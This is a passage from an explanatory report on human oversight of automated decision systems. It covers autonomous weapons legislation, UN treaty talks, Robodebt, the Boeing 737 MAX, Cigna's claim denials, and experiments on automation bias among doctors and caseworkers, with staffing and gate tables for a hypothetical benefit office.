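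A Pentagon official told the same outlet that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop". That claim goes further than the directive, which sets out how to approve weapons that choose their own targets. The disagreement may be partly about definitions, since *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) finds no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

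The Pentagon is reorganising around autonomous weapons. Its new Autonomous Warfare Command is due to begin operating by October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

### Bills on lethal force

Horowitz thinks Congress has an opportunity to require human judgment by law, and senators have proposed two ways to do so. Neither had become law by early December 2026. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment". This would give the Pentagon's phrase legal force, but NOTUS points out that the bill doesn't define what that judgment involves.

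U.S. Senator Adam Schiff's bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (HALO Act), would require the military to identify a commander for each engagement or class of engagements who is accountable regardless of how much AI contributed. That commander would exercise "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control". The weapon would have to record its targeting data and the operator's actions. An unmanned weapon that lost communications could attack only targets that a person had already selected.

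The rule on lost communications is the clearest reservation in either bill, and probably the biggest military handicap. An enemy could stop the weapon from taking on new targets by jamming its link, and the ability to keep working through jamming is one of the main reasons for wanting autonomy. For the accountability rule, the bill defines the responsible commander as the highest-ranking officer with authority over the weapon, who may be too far from the fighting to judge any particular strike. Because a commander can answer for a whole "class" of engagements, one decision might cover hundreds of attacks.

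Requiring a person to approve every target wouldn't guarantee human control either. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not ensure control when AI recommends targets and shortens the time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). NOTUS cites reports that Anthropic's Claude helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the US war in Iran, an average of one every 86 seconds. Many teams can work at once, so the average doesn't show how long anyone spent on a target.

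Early in that war, the US mistakenly struck a girls' school that its records listed as a military facility, reportedly because the data were out of date. It isn't clear that AI caused the mistake, but an officer who saw only the "military facility" label would have been in the same position as the caseworker who sees only an income figure.

### Nuclear weapons

The Senate's defence bill would also forbid the military from using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon. The principle has wide support. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

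Nobody could establish how accurately a machine detects nuclear attacks, because engineers have no record of real ones on which to test it, so the phrase "however accurate the machine" hardly applies. Acting on a single false alarm could kill millions of people. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would probably have involved far more missiles.

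Some strategists have argued for automating nuclear retaliation. If an attack could destroy a country's leaders before they had time to respond, an automatic system would guarantee retaliation, which might deter the attack. That benefit comes with a permanent risk of launching by mistake. Submarines that can survive a first strike offer much of the same deterrence and give people time to decide whether to launch.

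Petrov's job was to assess the warning, which is part of the analysis stage, and he had no authority to launch anything. A ban on letting AI make the launch decision would not by itself keep people involved in the analysis, and a president with a few minutes to act on a machine's warning may have little real choice. A useful rule would therefore also require people to check the warning against independent evidence.

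### The talks at the United Nations

States disagree over whether the laws of war need a new treaty on autonomous weapons. They have discussed these weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as landmines. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a few can block the rest. Their review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to the legal news site Jurist. Instead, a group of government experts will draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and only then will states decide whether it should be binding.

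The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing humanitarian law already governs these weapons. The legal argument has merit, because commanders must already distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm, whatever weapon they use. The US argued in a 2018 paper for the talks that autonomy can make attacks more precise, so a broad ban might lead to more civilian deaths. A ban would also be hard to verify, because the difference between a weapon that waits for approval and one that doesn't may be a software setting that an army could change after an inspection.

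Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that support or are open to one, although being open commits a government to very little. Supporters argue that lawmakers wrote the existing rules for human decision-makers. A commander who doesn't know what a weapon will strike, or when, can't judge whether the harm to civilians will be proportionate.

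The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has proposed a treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. Since 2021 it has asked states to prohibit those whose effects users cannot adequately predict and those that target people. The treaty would allow others within limits on targets, duration, area and scale, with a human able to supervise and intervene. In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement issued during the conference, the ICRC urged states to act now to preserve "meaningful human control".

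This proposal answers the argument about precision fairly well, because it still allows missile defence and some other attacks on military objects. It doesn't solve the problem of verification, but the same convention has banned blinding laser weapons since the 1990s without an inspection system, so states have sometimes thought a rule worth having even when they couldn't check whether others obeyed it. The opponents' legal argument is weaker than it looks, because the fact that the law applies doesn't settle how much a commander must know before launch. The experts will have to address that question in their draft, whether or not it becomes a treaty.

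Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward". According to Jurist, the ICRC said afterwards that it regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

### What stays with officials in the benefit office

No step in the benefit office resembles killing, so only the first three reasons apply. They justify human authority at fewer points than the provisional table included, but they add one that it left out, the choice of settings for the whole system. The new table assumes that tests have shown the software is more accurate than the caseworkers. Until tests show this, the provisional safeguards for income matching and refusals should stay.

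| Step | Reason for an official, apart from accuracy | Who should settle it if the software errs less |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the fraud cut-off and the acceptable error rate | Someone must answer for a choice that affects every claimant | A named senior official, who can also suspend the system |
| Completeness check | None | Software, with the existing check on claims that stay incomplete |
| Income matching | None for the classification itself, which has a right answer | Software, but an official must consider the claimant's account if they dispute the figure |
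| Fraud flag | Stopping the rent money on suspicion involves discretion, and the claimant should have a chance to respond | Software may flag, but an official decides whether to hold payment |
| Approval | None for a full award | Software for full awards, while partial awards follow the rule for refusals |
| Refusal | The claimant should be able to put their case to a person and receive reasons | An official, after offering a hearing, unless the claimant has confirmed the figures and declined one |
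| Recovery of overpayments | Writing off a debt or slowing repayment involves discretion about hardship | Software calculates the debt, and an official decides whether and how fast to recover it |

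## Building oversight in from first design to retirement

An official who makes the final decision to refuse a claim can correct only what earlier choices allow them to see and change. In the hypothetical benefit office, designers made most of those choices months before the first claim arrived.

Bank records don't give the reason for a deposit, so if the claim form has no space for loans from relatives, nothing in the file identifies the sister's three instalments as a loan. Software trained to minimise overpayments can do wider damage, because it will tend to recommend refusing any doubtful claim. When nobody gets to a case, the system's default determines the outcome, such as starting deductions for a debt unless someone objects. A caseworker who suspects a mistake can correct it only if the interface lets them open the deposits and reclassify them.

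The EDPS cites England's 2020 exam grading as an example of a faulty objective. Ofqual, the exam regulator, used an algorithm to standardise students' grades based on their schools' past results, and about 40 percent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Someone who reread one student's work could have disagreed with the grade, but would have found no error in the calculation, because the algorithm had done what its designers intended. An external advisory group examined the whole method but had no power to change it.

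Reviewers may also fail to notice a bias that designers could have removed. The EDPS describes experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some saw recommendations from an AI system built to reduce bias, and others saw recommendations from a system that was not. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones.

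### When frequent intervention means the system isn't ready

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* says that if a system needs frequent human intervention to work correctly or avoid harm, the organisation should not put it into production until it has dealt with the underlying risks. Human intervention can reduce the risks of a sound system, but organisations should not rely on it to make up for defects.

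The rule is sensible, but "frequent" needs a definition. Planned deferrals shouldn't count, because if the office's software hands 600 uncertain refusals a month to caseworkers, it is working as designed. The relevant measure is how often the software presents a wrong result as finished.

The number of overrides is also a poor measure of whether the software is ready for launch. In the earlier example, 86 of the caseworkers' roughly 146 monthly overrides were mistakes. If they had approved everything, there would have been no overrides, and the same software would have looked ready. The office should therefore have independent staff recheck a sample of the software's outputs.

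A rule based on overrides would also give managers a reason to discourage them. Poland's employment service ran a system from 2014 to 2019 that sorted job seekers into three groups and let advisers change the result. According to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or banned changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

### What the provider builds and what the deployer adds

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act divides responsibility for overseeing high-risk systems between providers and deployers. The provider develops a system, or has it developed, and puts its name on it, while the deployer uses it. Before the system reaches the market, the provider must build oversight measures into it, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or reverse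 that output, and stop the system safely.

Some oversight has to be built into the software. The Act's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, calls for built-in constraints, where appropriate, that the system cannot override. For instance, the benefit office's supplier could prevent the software from sending a refusal letter until an official has recorded a decision.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also check that any input data they control is relevant and representative, monitor the system, and suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

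This division follows what each party can control, but it lets each blame the other when caseworkers miss errors. The supplier decides whether a caseworker can open the deposits, while the office decides whether the caseworker has time to. A purchasing contract could address this by requiring both to test the system together before launch, with the office's own caseworkers and a realistic number of files. An office that commissions software and runs it under its own name can be both provider and deployer under the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the AI Act proposed by European Commission*, so it may have nobody else to blame.

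Article 14 does not specify how an organisation should prove that its overseers are effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments that measure whether oversight works. Only an experiment can show that caseworkers press an override button for the right claims, since a checklist can confirm only that the button exists. The extra cost seems justified for decisions that may lead to eviction.

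### Eight points at which to stop

A gate is a point in a project where work can't continue until a named person has accepted specific evidence. Canada's impact assessment creates two gates, one at the start of design and one before launch. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023), a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers the whole life of a system. Its four functions are to assign responsibilities ("govern"), identify the setting and its risks ("map"), test those risks ("measure"), and act on the results ("manage").

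Under "manage", NIST asks organisations to determine whether a system achieves its purpose and whether its development or deployment should proceed. It also asks them to make someone responsible for switching off a system that behaves in unintended ways. But the framework lets each organisation decide how much risk is acceptable, so an agency could follow every step and still launch a system that wrongly refuses one claim in five. The gates below set more specific conditions for a system like the benefit office's.

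| Stage | Decision about human authority | Evidence needed to proceed | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and legal basis | Which outcomes an official must settle, and who can cancel the project | A legal opinion on the exact calculation the software will perform | The proposal gives the expected savings but not the method |
| Data | Who can correct a record or add a missing fact | A comparison of sample records with claimants' actual circumstances | Claimants must disprove records that nobody has checked |
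| Model | Who sets the balance between wrongful refusals and wrongful grants, and which cases go to a person | Separate rates for both errors, for different kinds of household | The error rate is acceptable only if reviewers catch most mistakes |
| Interface | What a reviewer can open, change and stop | Caseworkers find and correct known mistakes in a prototype | Approving takes one click and correcting takes ten |
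| Trial | Who can end the project, and on what results | Results for software alone, caseworkers alone and both together | Managers have already announced the launch date |
| Launch | Which official authorises the system and can suspend it | Enough trained staff for the expected caseload, and a rehearsed shutdown | An organisational chart is the only proof of oversight |
| Updates | Who decides which earlier gates a change reopens | New tests of the software and of the people reviewing it | Reviewers learn of a change from its mistakes |
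| Retirement | Who can end the system, and who takes over its open cases | Staff who can process claims without it, and records for later appeals | The office keeps a faulty system because nobody can do the work by hand |

IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that, at launch, teams often wrongly assume a chart showing who is responsible for oversight is enough. The chart doesn't show whether that person has the training or time to do it. Many public bodies will also have to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers* explains that the assessment must describe the oversight measures and what the organisation will do if a risk occurs, and that the organisation must keep it up to date.

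Organisations can easily let an update through without a new test. The EDPS advises them to reconsider their oversight whenever they update a system, because a change in its logic can make reviewers' training obsolete. This matters even if the update makes the software more accurate, because caseworkers who have learned that it misreads family loans will keep looking for them, while the new version may make most of its mistakes on something else.

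The main problem when a system is retired is missing records. Article 26 requires deployers to keep a system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Six months is too short when a benefit office may discover an overpayment, or a claimant may discover a false debt, years after the decision. The office should keep the logs for as long as it can recover money based on them.

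### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme failed at the design stage. The government used it between 2015 and 2019 to recover supposed welfare overpayments. The software used fixed rules rather than machine learning. It took the annual income that employers had reported to the tax office, spread it evenly across the fortnights it covered, and compared the result with the income each person had declared.

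Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost the job, claimed benefits for the other half and declared no income (invented figures). Averaging would give an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those when the person earned nothing. The software would then calculate a debt, even though the person had declared their income correctly.

The law based benefits on actual fortnightly income. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), the official inquiry, traced how the government came to ignore this requirement. Its overview, reproduced in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), records that government lawyers raised the problem in late 2014. A briefing to ministers in February 2015 noted that the scheme would need new legislation, but by early March the proposal for Cabinet stated that it would not. The proposal left out income averaging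 and falsely claimed that the way the government assessed income would stay the same.

Staff handled the cases in the manual version of Robodebt that the government ran in 2015, but this did not fix the calculation. Like the online version, it relied on the tax office figures when a recipient did not reply. The lack of human checks in the online phase is therefore not a full explanation for what followed. The Commission did find "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts" during that phase, and *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (Murray, Cheong and Paterson, 2023) quotes this finding in arguing that cost savings can't justify removing human oversight altogether.

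Checking the files could not have fixed the problem either. ACS's *Court finds robodebt unlawful* reports that, in a 2019 case brought by a recipient, Deanna Amato, the Federal Court found that the decision-maker had "no material" capable of supporting a debt. A careful reviewer would have found an annual total in the file and approved the debt after confirming that the software had divided the total correctly, even though the debt had no legal basis.

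An official could have checked a possible overpayment by getting payslips from employers. Before Robodebt, compliance officers did this for about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. The new scheme began with 866,857 possible overpayments, which would have taken 43 years to check at the old pace. Its predicted savings depended on avoiding that work, so review thorough enough to protect people would have removed the reason for the scheme.

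Later gates failed too. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 percent of people contacted the department, so it should have expected to raise most debts without hearing from the person concerned. Nobody properly evaluated the pilots or tested the online screens with users. In September 2016 the department went from a limited release covering about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 notices a week. Recipients had to prove what they had earned up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months.

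On appeal, tribunal members set aside a number of debts because averaging could not prove them. The department followed the tribunal's directions in those cases but carried on averaging in the rest.

The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million, according to Federal Court judge Beach in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). The judge approved a further A$475 million in compensation in June 2026, more than six years after the government stopped relying on income averaging alone.

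The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that every new policy proposal state whether it needs a change in the law, with any legal advice attached. It also wanted agencies to have a system for alerting senior officials to tribunal decisions that raise significant legal issues. Carney (2026) argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that reforms since then have restored ways for individuals to correct errors but have neglected measures to prevent system-wide harm. If so, a future scheme could again keep running despite losing many individual appeals.

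### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had software called the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high relative to the oncoming air. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and in both accidents that sensor gave a false reading. MCAS could also activate again after pilots had corrected it.

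In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board reports that Boeing's safety analysis assumed pilots would recognise an unwanted MCAS activation and counter it, first with the normal controls and then, if necessary, by switching off the electric trim, the motor that MCAS used. Boeing tested this in a simulator by triggering the nose-down movement. But it did not simulate the faulty sensor, which in the accidents also set off a shaking control column and warnings about airspeed and altitude. The airline crews therefore faced several confusing problems at once instead of the single clear one given to the test pilots.

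Indonesia's transport safety committee also found, in its 2019 report on the first crash, Lion Air Flight 610, that Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals and training, which made it harder for the crew to understand what was happening. A US House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator and had called the result catastrophic. Official guidance assumed a response within four seconds, so Boeing had evidence against its assumption years before the crashes.

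An update had made the assumption more dangerous. Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual high-speed manoeuvres, then extended it to lower speeds and let it move the tail's stabiliser about four times as far in one activation. A change that large should have made Boeing revisit the earlier gates, including its decision not to describe the system to pilots.

Boeing's safety analysis had to hold for ordinary crews and maintenance workers, who sometimes make mistakes. It was therefore inadequate even though the Indonesian investigators also criticised the maintenance of the sensor and the crew's handling of the emergency. Before the aircraft returned to service, Boeing changed the software to compare both sensors, activate only once per event and leave pilots enough control to overcome it. This redesign was most of the remedy, and it gave pilots a task they could realistically perform. US regulators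 also required simulator training.

The benefit office could run an equivalent of Boeing's test by showing caseworkers a few files and telling them that the income figure might be wrong. Most would probably find the mistake. But the office needs to know how many such mistakes caseworkers find during ordinary work, without a warning, when forty files are waiting and there is a fraud flag on the screen.

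### Who should have to justify the system

Ben Green examined 41 human oversight policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require, so a promise of human review makes flawed systems appear safe.

Green proposes "institutional oversight" in two stages. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision and give evidence that any planned human oversight is effective. The public or its representatives would then review this justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only if they approved it. This would shift the burden of proof to the institution, which would have to show in advance that the system should be used, rather than leaving a reviewer to find something wrong with each output.

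One objection is that a full public review of the office's completeness check would waste time, so the requirement should depend on a system's impact level. A more serious objection is that agencies don't have to justify their existing human processes in the same way. If, hypothetically, caseworkers wrongly refuse 8 percent of claims and software would wrongly refuse 5 percent, a slow approval process would leave the worse method in place. The agency should therefore have to show that the new system is better than the process it replaces, not that it is close to perfect.

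Robodebt supports Green's account of the problem but raises doubts about the proposed solution, because institutional approval can make a bad system look legitimate just as a human reviewer can. Cabinet accepted the proposal without learning that it relied on averaging. In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, reported that the scheme's rules reflected the law, after the department had given the office misleading explanations. Ministers then cited the report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

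Approval is a stronger safeguard if outsiders can examine the calculation. The Royal Commission recommended that agencies make their business rules and algorithms available for independent experts to scrutinise, and that the government consider giving a body the power to audit automated decisions. An expert with the averaging formula and a copy of the Social Security Act could have quickly found the conflict between them. Publishing a fraud model in full might help people evade it, so an independent auditor may have to examine some systems in private.

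### Why people are still needed once the system is running

The main reply to Green is that evidence from the design stage cannot cover every case. A trial tests the software only on the claims and conditions the office thought to include. If a large local employer then starts paying its staff daily, thousands of bank records will look unlike any in the trial. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) points to a growing literature on monitoring systems whose behaviour engineers cannot fully characterise before deployment. Article 14 similarly directs human oversight especially at risks that remain after an organisation has met the Act's other requirements.

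Green's proposal can accommodate this, since Green asks for evidence that oversight works and doesn't ban oversight. But evidence about unforeseen problems is hard to get in advance. The office can measure how often caseworkers catch a known problem, such as misclassified loans, but not one that nobody has thought of. It can still give people what they would need to handle most surprises, including a way to record facts that the form has no box for, access to the original documents, and someone with the authority to suspend the software while they investigate.

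Discoveries also have to reach the people who can change the system. On the evening before the Lion Air crash, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same false sensor reading. They worked out that they should switch off the electric trim and landed safely. According to the Indonesian investigators, the crew didn't record in the aircraft's log that the control column had been shaking or which procedure had saved the flight. The maintenance staff and the next morning's crew therefore lacked that information. In the benefit office, a caseworker who recognises the sister's loan should report it to the team responsible for the income classifier as well as correcting the claim.

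## Giving reviewers the means to decide

A caseworker can report the sister's loan only after noticing it, and noticing it takes evidence, skill and time that the office has to provide. Two European data protection regulators have tried to set out what reviewers need. The Dutch regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, issued its draft guidance, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), for consultation in March 2025. The draft consists largely of questions for organisations, such as whether their reviewers could make the decision without the software. In the final version, published that July, the regulator asks for manageable workloads and genuine authority to override, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025). The EDPS checklist of 2026 is more specific about staffing and screens.

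Both documents are advice, and neither measures how much difference each condition makes. The best evidence on that comes from experiments with doctors.

### Evidence from outside the software

A reviewer who sees only the information the software used can check little beyond its calculations. In its draft, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens therefore asks whether reviewers have more information than the algorithm and whether they can correct its data. In the draft's examples, software may treat a huge sum as a sign of fraud when someone has misplaced a comma, or flag a warehouse worker for arriving late on the day of a dentist's appointment.

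In the benefit office, caseworkers would need the original bank statements, anything the claimant has written, and a telephone. Calls can be hard on the claimant too, since a question about money a relative gave them can sound like an accusation. The draft suggests training reviewers to recognise when asking is worthwhile. The EDPS adds that screens should hide sensitive data the reviewer doesn't need. This is difficult because a health problem may explain an odd pattern of income. The office could hide such details at first and let the caseworker open them.

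Reviewers can also have the right data in a form they can't use. In 1988 the crew of the US warship Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacker and shot it down, killing 290 people. According to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the screens did not clearly show how the aircraft was moving, so the crew had to compare readings and do calculations in their heads or on scrap paper. Office screens can mislead in less obvious ways. A fraud score shown in red suggests guilt, and a score of 0.5 means little to someone who doesn't know what is normal. People also tend to give too much weight to what they see first, which is a reason to show the deposits before the word "refuse".

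### Skill, and the limits of training

Reviewers need to know both the subject and the software, including how often the software is wrong and in what kinds of cases. Few people know both well. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests a "team-in-the-loop", in which caseworkers decide claims alongside colleagues who understand the algorithm. The EDPS recommends periodically testing people's decisions without the software, so that they don't lose the ability to decide without it.

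Experience only partly protects reviewers against bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives figures from the mammogram experiment mentioned earlier, in which 27 radiologists saw suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and then 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 percent.

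Training in AI doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 doctors had all completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group got the recommendations unaltered, while the other got a set in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six.

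The group with planted errors scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for the other group. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. Because half the cases were the same for everyone, the gap on the altered cases may have been about twice as large. Participants could choose whether to consult ChatGPT, and about 70 percent did, according to NEJM Clinician.

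The trial had no group working without AI, however, so the scores can't show whether some of the gap came from losing good advice rather than from believing bad advice. The trial also didn't compare trained doctors with untrained ones, so the course may have helped somewhat. But it clearly didn't fully protect the doctors from bad advice, and a benefit office shouldn't expect more from giving its caseworkers an afternoon of training.

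### Twelve minutes a case

The earlier estimate of 20 minutes for each refusal covered the whole task. Suppose that 12 of those minutes go on opening the deposits, checking the claim and deciding, and that other staff take over the letters and filing (these figures are again invented). The monthly workload is then

3,000 refusals × 12 minutes = 36,000 minutes = 600 hours

If a full-time caseworker has 120 hours a month left for review after training, meetings and breaks, the office needs five reviewers. The table shows the results for other numbers, assuming 20 working days a month.

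| Reviewers | Review hours a month | Minutes per case | Files per reviewer per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 240 | 4.8 | 75 |
| 4 | 480 | 9.6 | 38 |
| 5 | 600 | 12 | 30 |
| 6 | 720 | 14.4 | 25 |

An office with five reviewers has only four whenever one is ill. Review times also vary widely around the average. If some claims take three minutes and others 40, a reviewer under pressure will be tempted to rush the long ones, which probably include most of the disputed incomes and unusual households. The total also excludes hearings. If every claimant accepted the ten-minute call proposed earlier, it would rise to 1,100 hours, which would require more than nine reviewers.

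The EDPS recommends a maximum workload for each shift, no other tasks during oversight work, and "cool-down" periods for people who make high-stakes or emotionally demanding decisions. It doesn't give a number for the maximum, and Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens thinks no single number would suit every decision. Both are wary of reviewers working too fast. The Dutch authority's draft warns in particular about minimum daily targets, which encourage reviewers to handle more cases.

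An office that limits how many files a reviewer handles each day also needs a rule for the files over the limit. With two reviewers and a limit of 30 files a day each, the office could review 1,200 refusals a month, and another 1,800 would join the queue every month. Those claimants would go unpaid while they waited for a review meant to protect them. The office could hire more people, make interim payments until a reviewer is free, or narrow the set of cases that need review. Limiting each review to 4.8 minutes would let the two reviewers get through all 3,000 refusals, but they wouldn't have time to phone anyone about three deposits.

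### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In the Cigna denials mentioned earlier, doctors spent an average of only 1.2 seconds on each claim, or about 100 hours for all 300,000. A system called PXDX let them reject a claim on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. According to internal documents that ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reviewed, one medical director denied roughly 60,000 claims in a single month, which would take 20 hours at that average. At the same speed, the benefit office could refuse its 3,000 claimants in an hour.

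Cigna disputes the reporting and says it uses the technology to verify the codes that providers put on their bills, according to an account in The Hospitalist of a lawsuit that two members brought over the practice. If the process did only that, a second may have been enough, because software can compare a code with a list on its own. But then it is hard to see why a doctor was involved. A doctor who rejects a claim on medical grounds is supposed to have formed a medical opinion, which nobody can do in 1.2 seconds without opening the file.

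The times don't show how many denials were wrong. The chair of a congressional committee wrote to Cigna that members of its Medicare Advantage plans appealed about one in five refusals of prior authorisation, and that about 80 percent of those appeals succeeded (ProPublica). Those refusals were not PXDX denials, and people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the true error rate could be far lower than 80 percent.

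Managers can use review times to identify reviews that were too short for anyone to have weighed the case. A long review time is little evidence of careful review, since a file can be open while the reviewer is doing something else.

### Power to override, and somewhere to take a disagreement

Permission to override a system is of little use to a reviewer who doesn't know how to do it. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens describes a manager who receives an alert about an underperforming employee and sees at once that the system has linked the alert to the wrong person, but nobody has shown the manager how to change it.

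Fear can also discourage reviewers from correcting a system's output. In the Polish job-seeker scheme, the advisers' handbook noted that the system recorded every change, and a trainer warned advisers not to correct profiles "because the Ministry will check it". Advisers seldom corrected them. Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* also lists excessive workloads, poor training and unclear guidelines among the causes, so fear was probably only one of the reasons.

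The EDPS checklist includes recording and analysing every override. This is a sensible way to find faults in the software, but a similar record helped to silence the Polish advisers. One remedy is to record acceptances in the same detail. If overriding the software takes three written sentences and agreeing takes one click, tired caseworkers will tend to agree. Asking them in both cases which document they relied on would remove that bias and take perhaps half a minute a file.

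Organisations should still check the work of reviewers who are protected from punishment. The Dutch draft recommends assessing the quality of that work and giving reviewers feedback, without penalising honest mistakes. It also warns about pressure from the organisation's own interests, such as an insurance intermediary telling its staff not to decide in policyholders' favour too often. A savings target could put similar pressure on reviewers in a benefit office, even if nobody mentions overrides.

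The EDPS recommends a formal process for settling disagreements, including those between a reviewer and a system that reports high confidence. The process includes a tie-breaker and, if necessary, a decision by senior management. Caseworkers need this for hard cases. But if they must use it whenever they disagree with a high-confidence output, disagreeing will take much more work than agreeing, and the output will stand by default in most disputes. The office should instead let a caseworker's override stop a refusal immediately, and let the manager reopen the case if there is reason to.

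"Stop-the-line" authority, as the checklist calls it, is a separate power that lets an operator who suspects a general fault halt the whole system without risking reprisals. An operator in the benefit office who used it mistakenly would delay rent money for 7,000 households whose claims were fine. A switch that stops refusals and recovery but lets approvals continue would be safer, and operators would be more willing to use it.

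### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

It is unclear whether reviewers should decide before the software shows its recommendation, even though people may anchor on the first answer they see. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested both orders with 70 US doctors and a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its analysis with theirs. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85 percent, those who answered first and then revised scored 82 percent, and those without AI scored 75 percent.

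The difference between the two orders could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher, probably because the AI was good at these cases and anchoring on a good answer helps. The main argument for judging first is that it protects people when the AI is wrong, but Everett and colleagues didn't plant errors, so their trial can't show whether it does.

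Judging first also takes longer. Among doctors who followed the instructions, it added 92 seconds to a case that otherwise took ten and a half minutes. Ninety extra seconds on each of the benefit office's 3,000 refusals would add 75 hours of work a month.

In the trial, the doctors' answers also anchored the AI. When the AI could see the doctor's answer, its supposedly independent analysis included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48 percent of sampled cases, compared with 3 percent when it went first. A designer who wants two independent opinions therefore has to keep the caseworker and the software from seeing each other's answers until both are recorded. The office could then measure how often they disagree when neither has influenced the other, which it can't learn from the usual agreement rate.

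Having reviewers decide before they see the AI's answer is one of several designs that psychologists call cognitive forcing. Other designs make them wait for the answer or request it. In an online experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), *To Trust or to Think*, such designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than simple explanations did, but participants disliked the most effective ones. In an office, reviewers find ways around a screen they dislike, such as typing "refuse" every time to reach the recommendation.

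Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens proposes gentler ways to break up routine, including control questions and cases that the software did not select. A control question is useful only if the caseworker has to consult the file to answer it. A caseworker asked "Which document shows where the largest deposit came from?" would have to check the bank statement, but could tick a box marked "I have reviewed the evidence" without opening the file. In its draft, the authority also suggests varying how the software presents its results, but acknowledges that this may change the decision. That seems a poor trade-off for benefit claims, since two households with the same income could get different decisions because of a screen layout.

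### Explanations and confidence signals

In a recent experiment, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each (*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*). Those who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI. A diagnosis with little or no explanation produced no clear gain, and neither did a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each.

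Part of the gain may have come from better answers. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed its diagnoses. It got 16 of the 20 cases right that way, compared with 15 when it gave a plain answer and 13 when it gave a list and only its first choice counted. The radiologists' gain also shrank to 4.6 points when Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for decision time and text length.

According to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and can occasionally increase trust in wrong recommendations. A caseworker can still use an explanation as a list of claims to check, even if it doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. For example, if the explanation is "Three regular deposits indicate wages", the caseworker can look at those deposits.

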